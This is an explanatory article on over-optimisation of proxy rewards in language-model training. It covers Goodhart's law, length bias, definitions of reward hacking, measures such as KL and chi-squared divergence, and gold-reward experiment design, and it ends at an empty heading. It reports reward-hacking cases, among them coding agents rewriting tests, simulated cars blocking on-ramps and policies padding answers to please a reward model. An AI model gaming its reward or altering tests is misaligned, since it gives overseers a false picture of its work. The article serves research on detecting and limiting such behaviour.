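# Measuring over-optimisation against proxy rewards and testing whether slack reduces it

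## Proxy rewards and what it means to over-optimise them

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimising a proxy makes the real outcome worse. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot easily measure, such as test scores for education or citation counts for good research. The general observation is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law matters a great deal in machine learning because training automatically searches for whatever scores highest, and more computing power makes the search stronger.

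### A reward model that overrates long answers

Suppose a company wants a language model that gives helpful answers. The model is a neural network that serves as a policy, a rule for picking an answer (in other settings, an action) in each situation. An answer's true reward is how well it serves the person who asked, and nobody can score that directly for millions of answers. So the company shows people pairs of answers, records which one they prefer, and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score R, called the proxy reward. Training adjusts these scores until e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) comes close to the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. Only differences between scores affect this formula, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and comparing a proxy with something else requires fixing a common starting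 point first.

If the reward model overrates long answers, both of the common ways the company can optimise against it will favour longer answers. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the network. Both methods start from the reference policy, which is the model before anyone optimised it.

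Policies can raise their proxy reward largely by writing longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with reinforcement learning on three datasets. On WebGPT, a collection of questions that call for a paragraph or more, training raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To find out how much of the gain in proxy reward came from length alone, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That figure rests on few comparable answers, since the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. The share not due to length was 15% in a run that held the policy closer to the reference, and 53% on a dataset of technical questions.

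Some newer reward models underrate long answers instead of overrating them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school-level maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. An unbiased reward model would rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length, but none of the five did. An older model overrated the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, underrated them and could rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

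### Four ways a proxy fails under selection

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures by mechanism. Regressional failure affects every inexact proxy, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score. The top answer out of a hundred owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck. Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches cases where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when people prefer three paragraphs to one and the reward model extrapolates to thirty. Causal failure occurs when the proxy tracks something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story from colonial India, perhaps untrue,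 in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied these categories to reward models, and the length examples for extremal and causal failure follow theirs. They did not expect adversarial failure in their experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer. That assumption holds less well for newer models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list rewriting tests among the typical exploits of coding agents.

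The mechanisms differ in how they affect true reward. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. An answer with proxy reward p then has an expected true reward of p × V / (V + N), where V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise. If the variances are equal, expected true reward rises half as fast as the proxy. Whatever the variances, it never falls as the proxy rises. Gao and colleagues did see true reward fall, so something other than this kind of noise must have contributed. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure.

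El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the proxy makes very large errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With a normally distributed goal and a normally distributed error of smaller variance, they find a benign case in which the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among the highest-scoring outcomes, but the goal keeps rising without limit. A falling correlation therefore does not prove that true reward is falling. They also construct a case in which extreme errors are common and occur together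 with low values of the goal, and there the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

### A gap, a fall from the peak, a fall below the start

Researchers also use the terms reward hacking, reward gaming and specification gaming, which Wang and colleagues treat as synonymous or closely related. All of these terms are used for three different findings. The first is a gap, where the proxy has risen by more than the true reward. The second is a fall from the peak, where the true reward is dropping from its highest point but may still be above its starting value. Over-optimisation in the strict sense begins at this peak. The third is a fall below the reference policy, where the true reward is lower than if the designer had left the model alone.

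Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the proxy is x alone. Resources limit the choice to non-negative x and y with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25. If the optimiser leaves beauty unchanged until resources run out and only then trades it away, true value rises and then falls. From a start at (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25, which is still above its starting value. From (3, 3), it rises from 6 to about 6.58 and then falls to 4.25, which is below its starting value.

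| | Start at (2, 2) | Start at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Change in true value since the start | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| Gap between the two | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Fall from the peak | 1.75 | 2.34 |

Both designers use the same proxy and reach the same end point, but one ends up slightly better off while the other loses more than a quarter of the value they started with. The results differ only because one started from a better position.

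The length study by Singhal and colleagues shows that proxy reward can rise merely because answers get longer. It does not show that the answers get worse. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the reference policy's 58% of the time. Those judges may also favour length, and a policy that the researchers trained only on a length target, with no reward model, won 56% of its comparisons.

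An experimenter needs a substitute for true reward to see it fall. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward, the score of a large reward model that the policy never trained on, and found that it rose and then declined as the proxy reward kept improving. They define overoptimisation as optimisation that hinders the true objective, but when they compare policies of different sizes they also measure it by the gap between proxy and gold reward. Readers therefore have to check whether a given claim is about the decline in gold reward or the size of the gap.

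### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether raising the proxy could ever lower the true reward. Write J(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

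If no such pair exists, they are unhackable. Whether training would ever lead from π to π′ plays no part in it.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can decide by coin toss whether to clean. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen every day to cleaning only the attic on half of all days then raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.5.

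The definition is hard to satisfy because policies can be randomised. Suppose a pair is unhackable, and take one policy that is best on both rewards and another that is worst on both. Following the best policy with some probability and the worst otherwise gives a continuous range of mixtures between the two. Any policy π matches one mixture on proxy reward and one on true reward. If these mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So the two mixtures must be the same for every π, and the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The one exception is a reward that is the same for every policy and therefore useless as a target.

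Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without memory and show that it also holds among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. However, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. No learned reward model will meet the general standard, and ours certainly does not, because it favours longer responses. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", since a proxy can fail it by giving a low score to a very beneficial but elaborate behaviour that is unlikely to occur, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Hackability shows that a harmful policy change is possible, but not whether an optimiser will make it.

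Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. A designer picks a measure that correlates with the goal under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. The definition therefore has two conditions. First, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy (which they call the base policy) produces. Second, a policy optimised for the proxy must earn less true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation condition excludes proxies that anyone would expect to give bad results, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

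In one test, a simulated road network, the true reward is the negative commuting time of all vehicles and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal human driving. Self-driving cars optimised for speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In the language-model test, where a larger reward model again served as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37 and the policy optimised without restraint scored 9.16.

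The definition is usable, unlike unhackability, partly because it comes with a theorem that bounds the loss of a policy that stays close to the reference. But it misses some cases of over-optimisation. The designer who started at (2, 2) and lost most of an earlier gain has not suffered reward hacking by this definition, although anyone plotting the curve would say that the optimiser ran too long.

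### When a loss is a catastrophe

Neither definition measures how bad a loss is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a policy just below the reference and one far below it count alike under the Laidlaw definition, and that falling short of a very good reference need not be harmful. They propose a scale with two fixed points. Baseline value is the true reward to expect if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. Orthogonal value is the true reward to expect from a course of events unrelated to what people want; formally, a random course of events that is independent of the true reward function and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

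V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal).

At η = 1, the agent has destroyed all the value the world had beyond that of an arbitrary arrangement. In a worked example, a small grid world has a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase also ends up below the baseline, but only slightly.

They chose orthogonal value over the worst possible outcome because people usually worry about an agent with the wrong goal, and only a malicious agent would aim for the worst. In the building game Minecraft, the shortest programs fill the world with random blocks or with air. Either would erase a city that players had spent years building, without replacing it with the city they would most detest. The argument is informal, and they admit that it could fail under a contrived programming language. Nobody can yet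 compute the orthogonal value outside toy worlds. The reference policy remains the more practical baseline for a chatbot that pads its answers, a case closer to the vase than to the lost city.

If almost every proxy is hackable, designers can only improve the proxy or optimise it less. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation, unless they give up optimising rewards altogether. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that, for an idealised agent with a fixed goal about outcomes, constraining its capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable results. Slack is the general name for such restraint, in which the designer deliberately leaves available optimisation, capacity or proxy reward unused. Designers can introduce slack in several ways, from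 shortening training to shrinking the policy, but it always sacrifices some proxy reward that might have been worth having. The question is whether slack reduces over-optimisation enough to justify that loss, and what measurements would show it.

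## Measuring how hard a proxy has been optimised

To test whether slack reduces over-optimisation, researchers need to know how hard the proxy was optimised, but no measure captures this fully. They measure how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, how much effort went into moving it, or how rare its results would have been without optimisation. These measures can rank two runs differently, so the choice of measure can change an experiment's conclusion.

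### KL divergence

The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one question, with π the optimised policy and π₀ the reference policy,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. Experimenters then average over many questions.

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each, and the optimised policy gives A 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be 0 if nothing had changed and log 2, or 0.69, if the policy always gave A. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so anyone reporting a KL divergence has to state its direction. The convention here is to average over the optimised policy's answers, which is often called the reverse KL.

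In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI uses KL to measure the amount of optimisation and gives the special case of a policy that draws from the reference until an answer falls in some chosen set. The policy's KL is then the negative log of that set's probability under the reference. Accepting only the top 1% of answers therefore gives a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, as does accepting an arbitrary 1%.

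### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n is popular in these experiments partly because its KL has a formula. Give each answer a percentile u, the share of reference answers with a lower proxy reward. If there are no ties and no single answer is at all likely, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The winner of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's percentile therefore has density n uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for the reference. Selection depends only on rank, so n uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio π(y)/π₀(y). The average of log u over winners is −1/n, and so

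KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL in nats | Top share of answers with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.27% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 0.033% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.0045% |

The right-hand column gives the equivalent of each value for a simpler procedure, which redraws until an answer clears a threshold. Distance grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so large distances take very many draws. OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective started to fall, and matching that with best-of-n takes about 60,000 draws per question.

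Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. With two equally likely answers, the true KL cannot exceed log 2. It is 0.46 nats at n = 4, where the formula gives 0.64, and 0.69 nats at n = 64, where the formula gives 3.17. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. The formula is therefore safe to use for long free-text answers, which rarely repeat, but poor for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at n of about 20.

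Ties have the same effect. If a scorer marks answers only as pass or fail and 10% of reference answers pass, best-of-n cannot move further than log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference policy, however many answers it draws. Using the formula in such cases plots the policy too far to the right on a reward curve, which makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

Where answers repeat but rewards do not tie, Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate. It needs only ε, the reference policy's probability of the answer that won. With q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws all miss that answer, the estimate is

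q × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/ε).

In the two-answer case with n = 4, this estimate is 0.50, much nearer the true 0.46. It never exceeds the value from the old formula. It can vary a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring answer turns up in some batches and not in others, so it needs averaging. Threshold sampling has an unbiased estimate that requires no probabilities. If the first acceptable answer comes on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1). For example, acceptance on the tenth draw gives 2.83 nats.

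### Estimating KL for a trained policy

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, and summing over every possible string is infeasible, so experimenters sample answers from the trained policy, compute each answer's log-probability under both networks and average the difference. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its KL is too. At 0.04 nats per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a KL of 4 nats and one of 230 tokens has a KL of 9.2. A policy that learns to pad its answers can therefore double its total KL while the per-token average stays flat, which makes a reported KL hard to interpret unless the paper specifies whether it is the total or the per-token average.

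The plain average is unbiased but noisy. In the two-answer example, each sample contributes either +0.59 or −1.61, so a small batch can easily give a negative estimate, even though the true KL is never negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, measured the noise for two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true value, so it takes 40,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 10% of the true value.

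Schulman's remedy is to average r − 1 − log r, where r = π₀(y)/π(y). Since r averages to 1 over the policy's own answers, adding r − 1 leaves the mean unchanged. The result is also never negative. The standard deviation fell to 1.42 times the true value, so about 200 samples would be enough. Half the squared log-ratio had an equally low standard deviation, but its bias grew from 0.2% at a KL of 0.005 to 25% at 0.5. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes the same trade-off, with the squared version more accurate than the plain average in small samples and less accurate in large ones.

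Over-optimisation experiments often reach KL divergences of several nats, where Schulman's version can be much noisier than the plain average. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and measured its distance from the original on 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Schulman's version, applied to whole answers, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The larger spread came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the trained model almost never. When the trained model did write one, r was very large.

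Amini and colleagues propose a fix that requires little extra computation. At each position in a sampled answer, they compute the exact KL between the two networks' distributions over the next token, using the whole vocabulary instead of only the token drawn, and add up these values. The estimate stays unbiased, cannot be negative and never has a higher variance than the plain average. In their test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

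These estimators need text sampled from the policy being measured. According to the documentation for PyTorch's k3 token estimate, which implements Schulman's formula, the result estimates neither direction of KL if the tokens come from any other source. Large training systems often generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. Reweighting can correct for this, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that the weights become very noisy for long answers. Drawing a fresh sample for measurement is simpler. The paper also shows that an unbiased estimate of KL can still give biased gradients, so an estimator that is good enough for a plot may be wrong for a training penalty.

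### Why equal KL does not mean equal pressure

KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, but not in what direction. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers open with "Sure", and this is unrelated to their quality. A policy that always opens with "Sure" has moved 0.69 nats, and so has one that returns only the better-scoring half of the reference policy's answers, but only the second has optimised the proxy.

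Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence works well for measuring optimisation within a single method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce either improvement or over-optimisation. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended, so changes unrelated to reward can accumulate.

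A small move away from the reference policy can also have a large effect. Suppose 1% of reference answers exploit a flaw in the reward model. Raising that share to 10%, while leaving the other answers in proportion, takes a KL divergence of only 0.14 nats. But if the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, optimising it does no harm however far the policy moves. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses that case to argue that the damage depends on where the scoring errors lie relative to what the optimiser can reach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives experimental support for this. A method that kept the policy to answers of the kind the reward model had learned from avoided over-optimisation at larger KL, while an ordinary KL penalty failed at smaller KL.

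Even at similar KL, two methods that select on the same scores can produce different policies. Beirami and colleagues consider three answers, from worst to best, with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-3 has a KL of 0.32 nats from the reference, and returns the best answer 27% of the time and the worst about 3% of the time. Redrawing whenever the worst answer comes up has a KL of 0.36 nats, and never returns the worst answer but returns the best only 14% of the time.

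When a prompt is optimised, the length of the edit does not show how far behaviour has moved, so the KL of the resulting policy has to be measured separately. Wahi reports that an automatic edit to a production prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but did not improve the precision of the defects identified.

### Chi-squared divergence

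KL is also forgiving about rare answers that become common. The chi-squared divergence is much less so:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

It equals the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the optimised policy's answers, minus 1. In the 90/10 example it is 0.64.

Two policies can have nearly the same KL divergence from the reference policy but very different chi-squared divergences. A policy that returns only the top third of the reference policy's answers has a KL divergence of 1.10 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 2. A policy that gives a bizarre answer 10% of the time, where the reference gave it once in a million, has a KL divergence of 1.06 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. If reward models make their worst mistakes on answers unlike anything in their training data, the second policy is more worrying, and only chi-squared clearly distinguishes it from the first. For best-of-n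 without ties, chi-squared is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2. Increasing n from 64 to 8,192 multiplies KL by 2.5 and chi-squared by 131.

Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared in their bound on the loss of true reward because their definition of a good proxy rests on a correlation, which is calculated from squared deviations, and chi-squared is the matching distance. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that there is no reason to prefer chi-squared to other measures outside such a framework. It proposes a divergence closely tied to coverage, which is roughly the probability that the optimised policy gives an answer that optimisation made more than M times as likely. With M = 1,000, coverage is 10% for the policy with the bizarre answer and zero for the one that keeps the top third.

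The drawback of chi-squared is that it can depend heavily on answers missing from the sample. If the reference policy gives an answer one time in a million and the optimised policy gives it 0.1% of the time, that answer alone can raise chi-squared to about 1. A sample of 200 answers from the optimised policy would miss it 82% of the time, and the estimate would then be close to zero.

### Occupancy measures

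So far we have considered each answer separately, but an agent that acts over many steps can change its behaviour only slightly at each step and still reach very different outcomes. For example, suppose a robot is following a path that it cannot rejoin once it leaves. At each step, the reference policy leaves the path with probability 0.1% and the optimised policy with probability 1%. While both are on the path, their choices differ by only 0.014 nats per step. After 200 steps, the reference policy has left the path in 18% of runs and the optimised policy in 87%.

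The occupancy measure captures this difference. It is the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, usually with later steps discounted by a factor γ:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t).

Without discounting, the robot's share of time off the path over those 200 steps rises from 9% to 57%. The KL or chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures reflects that shift, but the per-step KL averaged over the run is only 0.006 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that was only a little more likely to give slightly less insulin moved typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

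Measuring occupancy is harder than comparing action probabilities because nobody has a formula for how often a policy reaches each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to tell the optimised policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A well-trained discriminator's output approximates the log of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, which can be used to calculate either divergence. The discriminator needs retraining as the policy changes, and its errors carry over into the measurement. This extra work is unnecessary for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, because the questions are the same under both policies and so the action and occupancy divergences are equal. The two differ once the model holds long conversations or uses tools.

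### Steps, inverse temperature and proxy reward

Training steps are easy to record, but they measure the amount of training, and the effect of a step depends on the learning rate. Gao and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run about quadruples the KL. Steps are useful for locating a checkpoint within one run, or for comparing runs with identical settings.

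Inverse temperature is a setting that theorists often use. Among all policies at a given KL, the highest average proxy reward belongs to one of the form

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)),

where r is the proxy reward and β the inverse temperature. At β = 0 this is the reference policy, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. If two equally likely answers have rewards of 0 and 1, β = 2.2 produces the 90/10 split and hence 0.37 nats. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the same β ten times as strong, so the number means little without the scale of the rewards. The notation is a trap as well. Beirami and colleagues use β for the weight on KL, so a larger β means less pressure, while in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) a larger β means more. And a network trained with a given penalty may stop well short of the policy in the formula.

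One can also measure optimisation by how far the proxy reward has risen above the reference policy's average. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike on this scale than on KL, but reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later peaked at a higher gold reward. Changes to the policy that don't raise the proxy reward don't count, which removes the problem of the policy that always says "Sure". However, a point on one reward model's scale may not equal a point on another's, so this measure works best when every run uses the same proxy.

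### Optimisation power in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is log₂(1/share), where share is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits. The measure needs an order of preference and a baseline that gives the probability of each outcome without optimisation. For a trained policy, the proxy can provide the order of preference and the reference policy the baseline. The measure can then be computed by sampling an answer from the trained policy and finding the share of the reference policy's answers that score at least as high on the proxy.

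Unlike KL, this count increases only when answers score higher on the proxy. Always opening with "Sure" adds nothing to it unless the reward model rewards that opening. The two measures also differ in size, with best-of-64 averaging 6.8 bits on this count against a KL of 4.6 bits (3.17 nats). An answer drawn with no selection still averages 1.4 bits, which an experimenter should subtract. The count also needs many reference samples. With 1,000 per question, it cannot measure anything above about 10 bits, because no reference sample will score as high as the answer.

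Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* also objected that the count ignores the number of trials and the resources used, so it measures what an optimiser achieved but not how hard it worked. Another objection was that producing ten million strictly alternating bits scores almost ten million bits, more than producing a pleasant song of the same length, although a few lines of code can produce the alternating string. Yudkowsky replied that alternation seems easy only to someone who has already spotted the short program, and that a blind search would find it harder than the song. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin should not land heads. It scores about one bit even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to make sure. The measure ignores side effects that the preference ordering does not cover, and the damage from over-optimisation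 is often a side effect of this kind.

### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on what differs between the runs.

| Experiment | Main scale | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with long free-text answers | KL from the formula | n |
| Best-of-n with short answers or a pass/fail scorer | n | KL estimated from answer probabilities or the pass rate |
| Reinforcement learning, one method throughout | KL per whole answer, from exact next-token distributions | Steps and answer length |
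| Best-of-n against reinforcement learning, same proxy | Proxy reward | KL, or bits where they are measurable |
| Different reward models, same method | KL | Each proxy's reward, measured from the reference |
| Agents acting over many steps | Divergence between occupancy measures | KL summed over the episode |
| Prompt optimisation | KL of the resulting policy | Number of edits tried |

Experimenters should report chi-squared divergence alongside KL when they are concerned about a rare exploit, provided the sample is large enough to contain one. If two reasonable measures give different answers about which run was optimised harder, the experimenter should publish plots against both. A form of slack that seems to reduce over-optimisation when runs are compared at equal training steps may only have slowed the policy's optimisation, which a second plot against KL or proxy reward would show.

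## Plotting true reward against optimisation pressure

A reward curve plots true reward against optimisation pressure. In practice, published curves almost always show a gold reward instead.

### The gold-reward experiment

Most experiments follow a pattern that Gao and colleagues set in 2022:

1. Choose a gold reward and treat it as the truth.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the reference policy and let the gold reward pick the winner of each pair.
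3. Train one or more proxy reward models on those labels.
4. Optimise against each proxy over a range of pressures, by raising n in best-of-n or by saving checkpoints during reinforcement learning.
5. Score the answers at every pressure with both rewards, after shifting each scale so that the reference policy averages zero.
6. Fit a curve to the gold scores, and report where it peaks, how high the peak is and how far the gold reward has fallen by the end of the sweep.

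Because the gold reward supplies the labels, the proxy's errors can come only from too little data, too small a network or imperfect training, all of which the experimenter can vary. Some researchers skip step 2 and test an existing proxy. The proxy and the gold reward then disagree from the start, so only changes in their disagreement are informative.

How often the proxy picks the right answer on a fixed set of pairs is easier to measure than the curve, but doesn't reliably predict it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two short stories was better, using labels from a larger gold judge, and then used these judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the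 judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher gold peak. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

### Choosing the gold reward

**A large reward model** usually stands in for true reward because it can score millions of answers cheaply and consistently. As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, experimenters generally make it much larger than the proxies to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture. The main danger is that the two networks share flaws. If both overrate long answers, padding raises both scores, and the curve keeps rising even though true reward may not. Gao and colleagues list this correlation among the reasons their results might not transfer to real settings. They also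 point out that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

The story experiment is vulnerable to this problem because Raychev and colleagues built the gold judge, the proxies and the policies from one family of models. In one setting, 94% of the stories a policy wrote at its gold peak opened with the same line. The researchers also asked a different judge, from the same family but not trained on their data, to compare the best policies from the two kinds of proxy. It preferred the policies trained by judges that answered at once in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). Eighty comparisons are too few to confirm or overturn the gold judge's ranking.

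**A held-out reward model** suits a project that has only human preference data. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback describes Anthropic's version. The company split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. This exposes errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not any bias of the raters, which would be in both halves. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used a similar model for a system that answers questions by searching the web. The held-out model's scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n up to n = 64. They expected the scores to be too optimistic at larger n, because enough selection would exploit the held-out model as well.

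**A judge's win rate** is the share of comparisons in which a strong language model prefers the policy's answer to a fixed alternative. A judge can also grade answers one at a time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

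Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the gap, since either judge may be strict or lenient. A constant bias moves a curve up or down but cannot make it turn. They concede that a bias that changes with the policy could make it turn. For example, if a judge penalises bullet points more than readers would, and the policy learns to use more of them, the gold curve would fall while readers were as satisfied as before. To check for this, they read the late answers, which consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Another check is to repeat the experiment with different feedback, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does by replacing its gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano.

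**Simulators and checkable answers** come closest to giving the experimenter a known true reward. Wahi constructed a world with five possible outputs and calculated every average exactly, so the results have no sampling error. With a proxy that overrated two rare, poor outputs, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. Someone still has to argue that the constructed world resembles a real one.

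Questions with known answers are more realistic. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions. By the end of training, its answers contained more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original model had got right, and got 4 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy is usually only part of what people want, though, and a policy's answers could become less clear or less polite without becoming less accurate.

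**Human raters** remove the need for one model to grade another, but they cost much more. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, each optimised to a different degree, and asked people to compare their summaries with those in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

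Raters in that project agreed with each other only about 67% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each rater randomly picked the wrong summary 21% of the time. Such errors would turn a true win rate of 70% into a measured 62%. They flatten the curve's rise and fall but don't move its peak. Biases that raters share are more serious. Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries than those in the dataset, and adjusting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 percentage points. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons for each point on the curve.

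### The original curves

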